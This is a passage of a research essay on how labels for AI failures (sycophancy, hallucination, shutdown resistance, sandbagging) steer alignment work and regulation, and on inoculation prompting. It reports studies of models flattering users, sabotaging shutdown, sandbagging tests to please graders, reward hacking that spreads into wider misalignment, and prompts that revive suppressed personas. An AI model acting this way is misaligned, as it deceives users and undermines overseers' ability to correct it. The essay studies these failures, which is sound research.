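Several findings suggest that accepting a user's framing has a different origin from validating the user. Base models already accept users' framing, and the preference data that Cheng and colleagues examined does not favour it. When the researchers rewrote users' posts in the third person, so that GPT-4o was no longer addressing the person at fault, its validation score fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but its framing score rose from 0.34 to 0.41. Validation seems to depend partly on speaking to the person concerned, while acceptance of framing may come from a more general tendency to work with whatever the prompt presents. If so, there is little reason to expect a penalty for flattery to reduce it.

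But an experiment by Cheng and colleagues complicates this account. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization, using pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed the user only if people had done so. Training against accepted framing did not reduce it, since the score on unsupported assumptions was 0.35 after training, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary model. Training against validation lowered the same score to 0.11. So a remedy can reduce a form of sycophancy it doesn't target and fail to reduce the one it does, and a developer can find out only by measuring both.

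Progress on familiar tests can hide this problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested recent small models on the older kinds of sycophancy (echoing opinions, giving in to objections and accepting false premises) and found nearly all rates at or close to zero. Yet when the same models judged conflicts from both sides, they told each party that it was not at fault in 60–80% of cases, even with a prompt designed to improve their ethical reasoning. This gap is large, although it comes from very small samples.

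OpenAI treated emotional dependency as a separate problem. When it released GPT-5, it described dependency as particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched in October 2025, and created new tests, including one for emotional reliance. This work was evidently still needed despite the reward for avoiding sycophancy.

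### Side effects

A model can lower its sycophancy score by becoming worse in ways that the score doesn't measure. *FIGS* (2026) showed this by having GPT-5.6-Luna write replies to minimize ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirectness and framing. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation. For example, a curt list of practical steps is a poor reply to someone writing about a bereavement, even though it isn't sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection in their Llama model, which, after training against validation, became less validating than people when responding to requests for advice.

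GPT-5 users complained of something similar. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal. OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question", which it distinguished from flattery, and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The person who started the thread was already annoyed that "Great question!" had begun appearing in replies. Whether the change made GPT-5 more sycophantic depends on whether routine praise counts as sycophancy, and a test can detect that kind of sycophancy only if its designers decided to count such praise.

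On factual questions, the main side effect of reducing sycophancy is that the model resists correction from users who are right. A developer who thinks the model gives prompts too much weight will test whether it still accepts good corrections, while one who thinks it has learned to flatter may see no reason to.

### Recurrence in the next model

Unlike a rollback, a penalty is something a developer can use again on the next model. But if the instruction data or the users' ratings still teach sycophancy, every new model will need the penalty, and any form of sycophancy that the measure misses will return each time.

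Later training can also undo an improvement. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers on SycEval 24.5% of the time after a middle stage of training, which followed pre-training, and 53.4% of the time after instruction tuning. A developer who measured sycophancy only at the earlier stage could have concluded that the problem was under control.

The models of 2026 still vary widely in how often they adopt users' suggested answers, even within one company, as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 show. OpenAI has changed how it groups its tests. The GPT-5 system card had a section named after sycophancy, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has none among its sections on safety, health and alignment. It does have sections on deceptive interactions with users, conversations about mental health and training in "alignment values", each of which could cover part of the problem.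 OpenAI may still measure sycophancy, but without the heading, outsiders will find it harder to track whether the problem recurs from one model to the next.

A developer could check whether the cause was still present by training a small version of the next model without the penalty. If that model was no more sycophantic than one trained with the penalty, the developer could probably drop the penalty. If sycophancy returned, the developer could repeat the experiment with different ratings or different instruction data to learn which to change.

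## How categories have directed alignment research and policy

Experiments like that take time and money, and researchers and regulators usually choose what to work on before anyone has run them. A failure's name often guides the choice. Since 2025, researchers have proposed new explanations for three other failures, so we can compare what the old names implied people should do with what people did after they had new ones.

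### Hallucination as guessing

Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states a plausible falsehood, is named after a fault of perception. The name suggests that the model lacks knowledge or is not relying on its sources. Many of the usual remedies are meant to supply what is missing, through cleaner data, larger models or web search.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes much of the hallucination problem to how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns it 0.4 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns it none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

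They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and charging it for mistakes:

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the model that is 40% sure would lose 1.4 points on average by guessing.

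Grading may explain why hallucinations survive later training, but they start in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on them by using a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, on a test set with half of each:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V / E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and invalid statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. The sorting rule accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/E, or 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. The rule's error rate is 50%, because valid statements make up half the test and it rejects them all. Since δ is 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model would write a wrong date.

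Other errors have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted them reliably by spelling the word out. So "hallucination" covers some errors that a better model can fix and others that a model can avoid only by looking up the answer or declining to give one.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tested whether ordinary grading discourages a fix for hallucinations. Each model answered each factual question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows average scores on 4,326 questions.

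| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with the fix | Score with a stated 1-point penalty | Same score with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would have rejected the fix based on accuracy but adopted it based on the penalized score. But nobody trained a model under the new grading, so we don't know how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had aimed for the penalized score from the start.

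The new explanation mostly changed where the researchers wanted to act. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Their new suggestions were to state the penalty in each question and to include it in the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards. This was still a proposal in April 2026. It also moves some responsibility from the companies that train models to the people who design benchmarks. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they first made the argument. OpenAI could penalize confident errors in its own training without waiting for the leaderboards to change, although its models might then look less accurate.

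Other explanations of hallucination imply different work for developers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes confident fabrication as reward hacking, since raters often prefer confident answers and reward models learn that preference. A developer who accepted this explanation would work on the reward model before the leaderboard. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input, in which case developers can only manage hallucinations and warn users about them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The last two positions are compatible if the proof counts declining to answer as a failure to match the truth.

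### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown. The sabotage looked like self-preservation. If it was, a developer has to train that drive out of the model or prevent the model from accessing the shutdown mechanism.

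Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. They read the model's reasoning and found that when it didn't comply with the shutdown, it was trying to finish the problems or save its work. They then changed the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

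| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

These figures count anything other than immediate compliance as resistance, including looking through files first. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 trials each. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They called the problem an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and said the experiment was poor evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

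Palisade had less success with clearer instructions, one of which said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's models resisted less than before, but still often. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's prompts in their setup and found them less effective than their own. Small differences in wording evidently matter a lot.

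A critic objected in the comments on the post that ambiguity was the wrong diagnosis. The model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and the same reasoning could lead a more capable system to resist control in many other situations, too many for a developer to write an instruction for each. One reply was that a model can protect a particular task without a general tendency to preserve itself, and that this narrower explanation explains everything in the experiment.

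Both sides accept the same results, and one of Palisade's researchers has agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. They disagree about what to fix. Blaming ambiguous instructions leads to better prompts, while the critic's diagnosis leads to changing how training makes models weigh a task against human control. The critic's approach would matter more for systems that work for days on tasks that instructions can't fully specify.

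Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, varied the instructions across thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Its title attributes the resistance to the unfinished task. The study also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to outrank the user's messages. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain this result.

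People still often describe such behaviour as self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns, avoiding harm to other agents, or showing something like solidarity. A version of the study with clear priorities, like the one Google DeepMind used, would help check whether any of these explanations is needed.

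### Deliberate underperformance

Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study in 2025 on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers would reject. One test measured sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, and the researchers intended it to reveal whether a model wanted to be deployed. A version of o4-mini trained against covert behaviour did not sandbag in any of 600 trials. After further training to improve its capabilities, it sandbagged in 14 of 600.

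If this was scheming, the capability training had begun to undo the safety training, and the obvious remedy was more safety training. But when the researchers read the model's reasoning in the 14 cases, they found that the model often ignored the question and tried to work out how the test would be graded. It seemed to have concluded that the developers wanted a low score, so it produced one. The researchers called this "reward process sycophancy". A second model, which they used to classify the reasoning, found this pattern about 12 percentage points more often after the capability training.

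On this reading, a developer should examine what the capability training rewards and make the purpose of the test clear before treating a low score as evidence of scheming. The researchers left the analysis out of the final paper because they had not had time to check it thoroughly, and they doubted it was the whole explanation. Fourteen cases is also a very small sample. The two organizations later measured reward-seeking directly, in 2026, but it is unclear whether this finding prompted that work.

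The new name could mislead people too. The model was trying to satisfy a grader, and fixes that stop models from flattering users may not address that. The behaviour has more in common with Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in the shutdown experiment. When the model resisted despite an advance warning, it wondered in 89% of cases whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Models that have learned to look for the hidden point of a test may resist shutdown in one test and fail on purpose in another. Researchers who label these results "self-preservation" and "scheming" could miss the connection.

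### Two jobs for alignment researchers

The distinction between outer and inner misalignment, which separates flawed training objectives from flawed learning, has also guided how researchers divide their work. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's description of a two-step strategy, in which researchers first develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. Better raters, reward models and penalties for agreement belong to the first step. The second includes experiments like CoinRun and attempts to read a model's goals from its activations.

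Turner argued in 2022 that this plan makes alignment harder, for three reasons.

An objective for the first job has to withstand a system that maximizes its score. Suppose developers want diamonds and train a system to maximize an expert's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce. A plan that fools the expert then scores as well as one that works. Turner points out that nobody has found an objective safe enough to optimize this way, even for tasks as simple as making diamonds or copying a strawberry.

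The plan also assumes that the training objective must describe what the developers want. Turner instead compares the objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it shapes. In his view, rewards strengthen whatever processes in the network produced the rewarded behaviour.

Finally, the second job requires a system that cares about its objective and nothing else. Turner says nobody has ever observed such a system, and that humans did not get their values that way. People care about their friends, for instance, not only about the reward signals in their brains.

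For sycophancy, this means a developer can ask which process each training example strengthens, without needing a perfect measure of honesty. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 is 6 may strengthen deference as well as arithmetic, whereas rewarding it for correcting a user who says 5 strengthens only arithmetic. The developer would therefore train on conversations in which users are wrong, the same remedy that the label "goal misgeneralization" suggests, without having to decide whether the failure is outer or inner.

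Turner's criticism applies mainly to plans that make a system optimize a grader, and he does not reject every use of the two terms. His case that his alternative is easier is weaker, because the alternative depends on predicting what training will strengthen. For example, nothing obvious in OLMo 3's preference data indicated that training on it would increase sycophancy. Some researchers who accept much of Turner's argument keep a looser version of the plan, in which developers specify good rewards and then check that the model behaves acceptably, whatever goal it has learned. Others consider the split a useful starting point but warn against expecting a separate solution for each half, since tools for reading a model's internals could help with both.

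### Diagnostic manuals for AI

While Turner wanted researchers to rely less on two broad categories, others have proposed dozens of narrower ones modelled on medicine. *Psychopathia Machinalis*, which Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published in 2025, describes 32 disorders of AI systems, grouped into seven categories by the kind of function that goes wrong. Jihoon Jeong, who trained as a doctor, proposed a clinical discipline for AI models in *Model Medicine* (2026) and a standard form for case reports in *M-CARE* (2026).

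*M-CARE* opens with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which people variously called sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking and over-optimization. Jeong wants to replace such labels with diagnoses based on mechanisms. The five groups are:

- performance artifacts of RLHF
- instructions that override the model's trained behaviour
- problems of context and memory
- problems of identity and adaptability
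- stress, methodology and boundary conditions

Developers are supposed to choose a fix based on how they categorize the failure, writing a new prompt if the fault is in the instructions and retraining the model if it is in the weights.

This works only if the investigator knows the mechanism. The first group is named for a cause, so placing sycophancy there would assume that cause, which is disputed because some open models were already sycophantic before any RLHF. DSM-II made the same mistake when it defined phobias by an unproven theory of their origin.

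Jeong acknowledges that there is little evidence so far. *M-CARE* grades its 20 cases on a four-level scale, and none reaches the top level, which requires independent replication. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, in which instructions overrode a model's usual cooperative behaviour. The effect ranged from 0.75 on Jeong's index in a trust game to 0.10 in chess. This result doesn't establish that two investigators would give the same model the same diagnosis. Testing that would require separate teams to diagnose the same models without conferring, as clinicians did with patients in the DSM-5 field trials.

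There is even less evidence on treatment. *Model Medicine* calls its therapeutic framework "entirely theoretical", and although every *M-CARE* report must discuss treatment, recommending a treatment doesn't test whether it works. A proper test would take models with the same behaviour but different diagnoses and try both treatments on each. Klein's colleagues did something similar when they gave imipramine to phobic patients with and without panic attacks. Without such tests, the manuals risk the same reification as the DSM.

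### Sycophancy as a consumer harm

Regulators can act on a harmful product without knowing how it became harmful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should do so for sycophancy. The study found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed that person's behaviour 51% of the time.

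In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because earlier participants had often taken neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. This matters to a regulator deciding whether flattering advice causes harm.

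In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a significant difference to their judgments. A rule that required chatbots to sound less friendly or to identify themselves as AI would therefore probably not prevent this harm.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to fix sycophancy because their customers like it. They want sycophancy recognized as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and suggest that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release. Existing law already has other categories, which require different proof and lead to different remedies.

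| Legal category | What someone would have to show | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled customers, for example by advertising flattering advice as objective | Honest advertising, disclosure or a fine |
| Unfair practice under US federal law | Substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | An order to change the practice |
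| Defective product | The design, or a missing warning, caused a particular injury | Compensation, and pressure for a safer design |
| Distinct category of harm | The model is more sycophantic than the rules allow | Changes before release |

The findings would help satisfy part of the test for unfairness, because participants often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair, and people can't easily avoid a bias they don't notice. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, because being slightly less willing to apologize is much less serious than losing money or becoming ill.

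Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists reports of financial and medical harm, emotional dependence, delusions and self-harm. It suggests asking companies whether they tested if flattery keeps people using the product, whether executives' pay depends on growth in users, and who approved the release. These questions concern business decisions as a possible cause, and they suggest a remedy that none of the alignment categories does, which is to keep the people responsible for revenue out of safety decisions.

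Officials and courts have begun to use several of these approaches. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their claims included defective design and failure to warn. That December, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for independent audits, among other safeguards. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind children to take breaks. It addresses some of the worst outcomes on Georgetown Law's list but does not regulate sycophancy itself.

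Regulators who treat sycophancy as a consumer harm do not have to decide whether reward hacking or biased preferences explain it, but auditors still have to define the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues count explicit endorsements of what a user has done. A company could lower that count while its chatbot still accepts the user's account without question. GPT-5's mixed results on ELEPHANT make this a real possibility.

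### Whether labels lead or follow

It is unclear whether each new label redirected the work. For hallucination and shutdown resistance, the label seems mostly to have followed the evidence or the remedy. Error penalties existed long before anyone called hallucination an incentive problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the shutdown instructions to test their explanation, and described the behaviour as an accident risk after the resistance had disappeared.

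The older labels may have had more influence because they helped determine which experiments researchers ran. Researchers designed the sandbagging test to look for a desire to be deployed, so they were already thinking about scheming when they saw the odd results. Labels may also have shaped research on sycophancy, where most papers measure open agreement with a claim. The early definitions may have led researchers to measure this, or researchers may have chosen questions with checkable answers because those are easy to score.

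Counting papers, grants or laws before and after a label appears would not show whether the label influenced them. A dramatic failure such as the GPT-4o update can produce a popular label and new funding at the same time, even if neither causes the other.

An experiment could test whether the label given to a failure changes how engineers fix it. Researchers could give engineers the same transcripts, reward scores and training data samples from a sycophantic model, then randomly assign them to three groups. They would tell the first group that the model had a reward hacking problem, tell the second that it was goal misgeneralization, and give the third no label. If the first group mostly asked to change the reward model and the second mostly asked for new training conversations, the label would be directing the repair. Funders could run a similar test by having reviewers score the same research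 proposal under different descriptions.

Ideally, researchers would record what the engineers then did as well as what they proposed, because a label can become common without changing treatment. This seems to have happened with disruptive mood dysregulation disorder.

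## When naming a behaviour in training changes what the model learns

Renaming a failure may change what engineers do about it, but it doesn't change the model itself. People, however, can react to their own labels. The philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which classifying people changes them, so experts then have to revise the classification. He concluded that kinds of people are "moving targets", unlike electrons, which behave the same whatever physicists call them.

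Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that Hacking conflated looping with ordinary feedback. Almost any diagnosis produces feedback, since someone who learns that they have depression may feel and act differently. True looping requires the label to change many people in the category in the same way, and by enough that the definition no longer fits them. Tsou accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, and thinks it may have helped create a Western subtype of depression centred on guilt. But he considers looping much rarer than Hacking did, because most people's reactions to a diagnosis of depression give psychiatrists no reason to change the criteria.

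Labels could affect language models too, because some of the text that models learn from describes how AI systems behave. Developers can also attach a description to each training example. The effect of a label is easier to study in models than in people, because researchers can train two copies of a model on the same answers and vary only the description.

### The same answers with a different request

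In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this wider misbehaviour did not appear in the original tests when the training examples contained the same code but showed the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

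Two teams independently developed this idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. It has four steps:

1. Collect training examples that show a behaviour the model should learn together with one it should not.
2. Add an instruction to each example that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the answers unchanged.
3. Train the model on these examples.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

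Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, GPT-4.1 almost never used Spanish on new questions afterwards, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

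Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the model was already more likely to produce the examples. If an instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, the model can produce them without becoming more likely to answer in Spanish in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, turned this into a rough formula:

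change in the behaviour without the instruction = k × (level in the training examples − level that the instruction alone produces)

Here k measures how much of the effect of training carries over when the instruction is removed. In a small test it was usually close to 1. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time and its training examples show agreement 90% of the time. If the instruction alone raises agreement to 80%, training adds only 10 points, so with k = 1 the model agrees 30% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction has no effect, training adds 70 points and the model agrees 90% of the time.

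The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one, it will stop the model from learning either. In one test, asking for playful answers during training kept a model from learning to be playful but also from learning to be empathetic, probably because playful answers tend to sound empathetic.

### Inoculating against sycophancy

Wichers and colleagues also tried the technique on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 32 for 192 and 160. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and work through the steps. As with the coin that was always in the same place, nothing in training separated confirming correct answers from confirming whatever the user said, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers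 too.

Most of the instructions that told the model the user was correct, or told it to behave as if they were, made the finished model less sycophantic, both on common divisors and on other kinds of problem. Most also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on common divisors. Training normally and warning the model afterwards that the user might be wrong did much less. Even the best of the seven warnings tested reduced sycophancy only slightly.

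The instruction's exact wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Before training, a developer can try to choose a good instruction by measuring how sycophantic each candidate makes the model. But this measure had a correlation of only 0.57 with the instruction's success, so it accounts for about a third of the variation.

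Most instructions to praise the user failed to reduce false agreement, and some increased it. They did reduce how often the model praised users who were wrong. Each kind of instruction worked mainly on the behaviour it described. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that models represent agreement and praise separately, and here the distinction determined whether a remedy worked. A developer who thought of sycophancy as flattery and wrote the instruction to match would have trained a model that still endorsed false answers, but with less praise. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of maths problem.

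Inoculation prompting can also fail to suppress sycophancy at all. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on answers that were both sycophantic and in capitals, and an instruction asking for sycophancy during training did not suppress it. Base models follow instructions unreliably, so the instruction probably did little to bring out the behaviour.

### Reward hacking and what a model associates with it

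The best-known use of the technique is at Anthropic. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, found that models that learned to exploit their rewards during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues summarize the team's attempts to prevent this. Ordinary safety training removed the wider misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the spread by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using this method when training Claude.

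MacDiarmid and colleagues think a model learns from its pre-training text that this sort of cheating goes with other bad behaviour. When reinforcement learning then rewards cheating, it also strengthens what the model associates with cheating. Permission breaks the association, because someone who has permission to do something is not cheating. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the Anthropic team also tested this explanation more directly by training on documents that cut the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and that this eliminated the wider misalignment.

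So the harm from reward hacking depended partly on what the model had learned to group it with. The same could be true of sycophancy. A researcher could test this by giving one copy of a model documents that treat flattery as cheating, giving a second copy documents that treat it as misplaced politeness, and then training both on the same flattering answers. If only the first copy went on to cheat at coding, the category would have changed what the model learned from the same answers.

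In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and Riché and colleagues note that an instruction allowing reward hacking can lead the model to hack more. The method therefore suits a developer who can't remove the hacking and wants to contain its effects. Adding the instruction after the attempts are finished isn't a safe alternative. When MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote finished attempts to include it and trained a model to imitate them, the model still became misaligned, especially when working as an agent.

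### What the words have to mean

Adding any instruction in training and removing it later might keep a behaviour from carrying over, simply because the two situations differ. Tan and colleagues tested this with a placebo, an instruction that closely resembled one of their successful ones but did not mention that the model's code contained errors. It had no protective effect.

They also gave meaning to arbitrary labels by teaching a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob and in capitals when the prompt called it Alice. They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" in these training prompts reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so such learned associations are not fully reliable.

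O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did something similar with an invented word and a 120-billion-parameter model. Before the model had any training as an assistant, they trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely in the context this word names but behave well everywhere else. They later trained it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the named context, and then tested it without the name.

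| Training | Gave risky advice | Misbehaved in other ways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label in the prompt, no documents about it | 49% | 41% |
| Label in the prompt, after documents about it | 21% | 17% |

The model still learned harmless features of the same answers, such as writing in German. But the method was unreliable on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. An ordinary inoculation prompt also stopped more of the risky advice than the method did. Plain words that the model already understands seem to work better as a label than an invented term with a long explanation.

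### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted behaviour and show it only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models behaved well with no system prompt but misbehaved when told to be direct and honest. The same prompt did not make the original model misbehave.

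In another test, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Adolf Hitler 31% of the time when asked questions in a particular format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs. When the researchers put that sentence back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between runs. A developer who adds an instruction forbidding the behaviour could therefore trigger it.

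The Anthropic results may be less vulnerable to this because Anthropic's models learned from answers they had written themselves and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both help. In one test, they trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the training instruction when asking other questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to these 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data, along with other changes to that data, lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These experiments trained models by imitation, so they only approximate Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

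The relapses are hard to find because nobody can test every prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activations close to those produced by the training instruction. This closeness predicted relapses better than similarity in wording did, so developers could use it to decide which prompts to test first.

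Riché and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replacing the instruction with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, trained to produce only the unwanted behaviour. They attached this adapter and kept its weights fixed while a second adapter learned from the mixed examples, then removed the first. Their main tests found no new triggers with the basic version of this method. Versions of it were also the only methods that partly suppressed sycophancy in the base model where the instruction had failed. The basic version kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting, and results varied too much across nine experiments to say how large the overall advantage is.

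### Training text about AI misbehaviour

Pre-training text also includes science fiction, news stories and research papers about AI that deceives people or seeks power, without any developer planning it. Some researchers worry that training on such text makes models more likely to behave this way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. Two versions had extra documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced difficult situations and behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked each version to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, some about sycophancy. They had written the extra documents to match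 one set of scenarios and kept a second set separate.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, separate scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter also removed friendly and neutral discussion, so we can't tell whether the stories of misbehaviour were responsible. Adding more bad examples raised the rate by only six points, and only on scenarios the documents had covered. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the first two versions may not have had much of a preference.

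The benefit of good examples is clearer, since it carried over to the separate scenarios. It also lasted through later training. After all four versions had the same assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this point, perhaps because a behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But bad examples did have a lasting effect in some further runs that added them only near the end of pre-training.

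Many of the good documents described an AI system that considered the harmful option and rejected it. This suggests that how a text presents misbehaviour matters more than whether it mentions it, so researchers need not avoid writing about it. But the models were small, the test was multiple choice, and the researchers trained each version only once. The good documents also didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment when it was later trained on harmful data. MacDiarmid and colleagues' documents did prevent it, but those dealt specifically with the link between reward hacking and other bad behaviour.

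### How close this is to looping

In each of these experiments, an instruction or adapter supplied the unwanted behaviour during training, so the model's own weights had to change less. This does not require the model to understand that a description applies to it, as a person who changes after a diagnosis usually does. The invented word had no effect until documents gave it associations, and the adapter worked without any description.

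Hacking did allow for looping without self-awareness. He pointed out that an autism diagnosis can affect children through the people around them. Tsou extends the point to marijuana. After governments classified it as an illegal drug, growers moved it indoors and bred much stronger plants, and botanists had to revise their classification of the species. Models resemble the plants more than the patients, because the category affects them through what developers do.

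Even so, it isn't clear that the models' behaviour has forced anyone to revise a category, which Tsou's definition of looping requires. The nearest example is the new term "conditional misalignment", which researchers needed to describe models that pass the usual tests but misbehave under particular prompts. But Dubiński and colleagues got the same pattern by mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones, without labelling either, so the attempted remedy changed the failure whether or not it involved a label.

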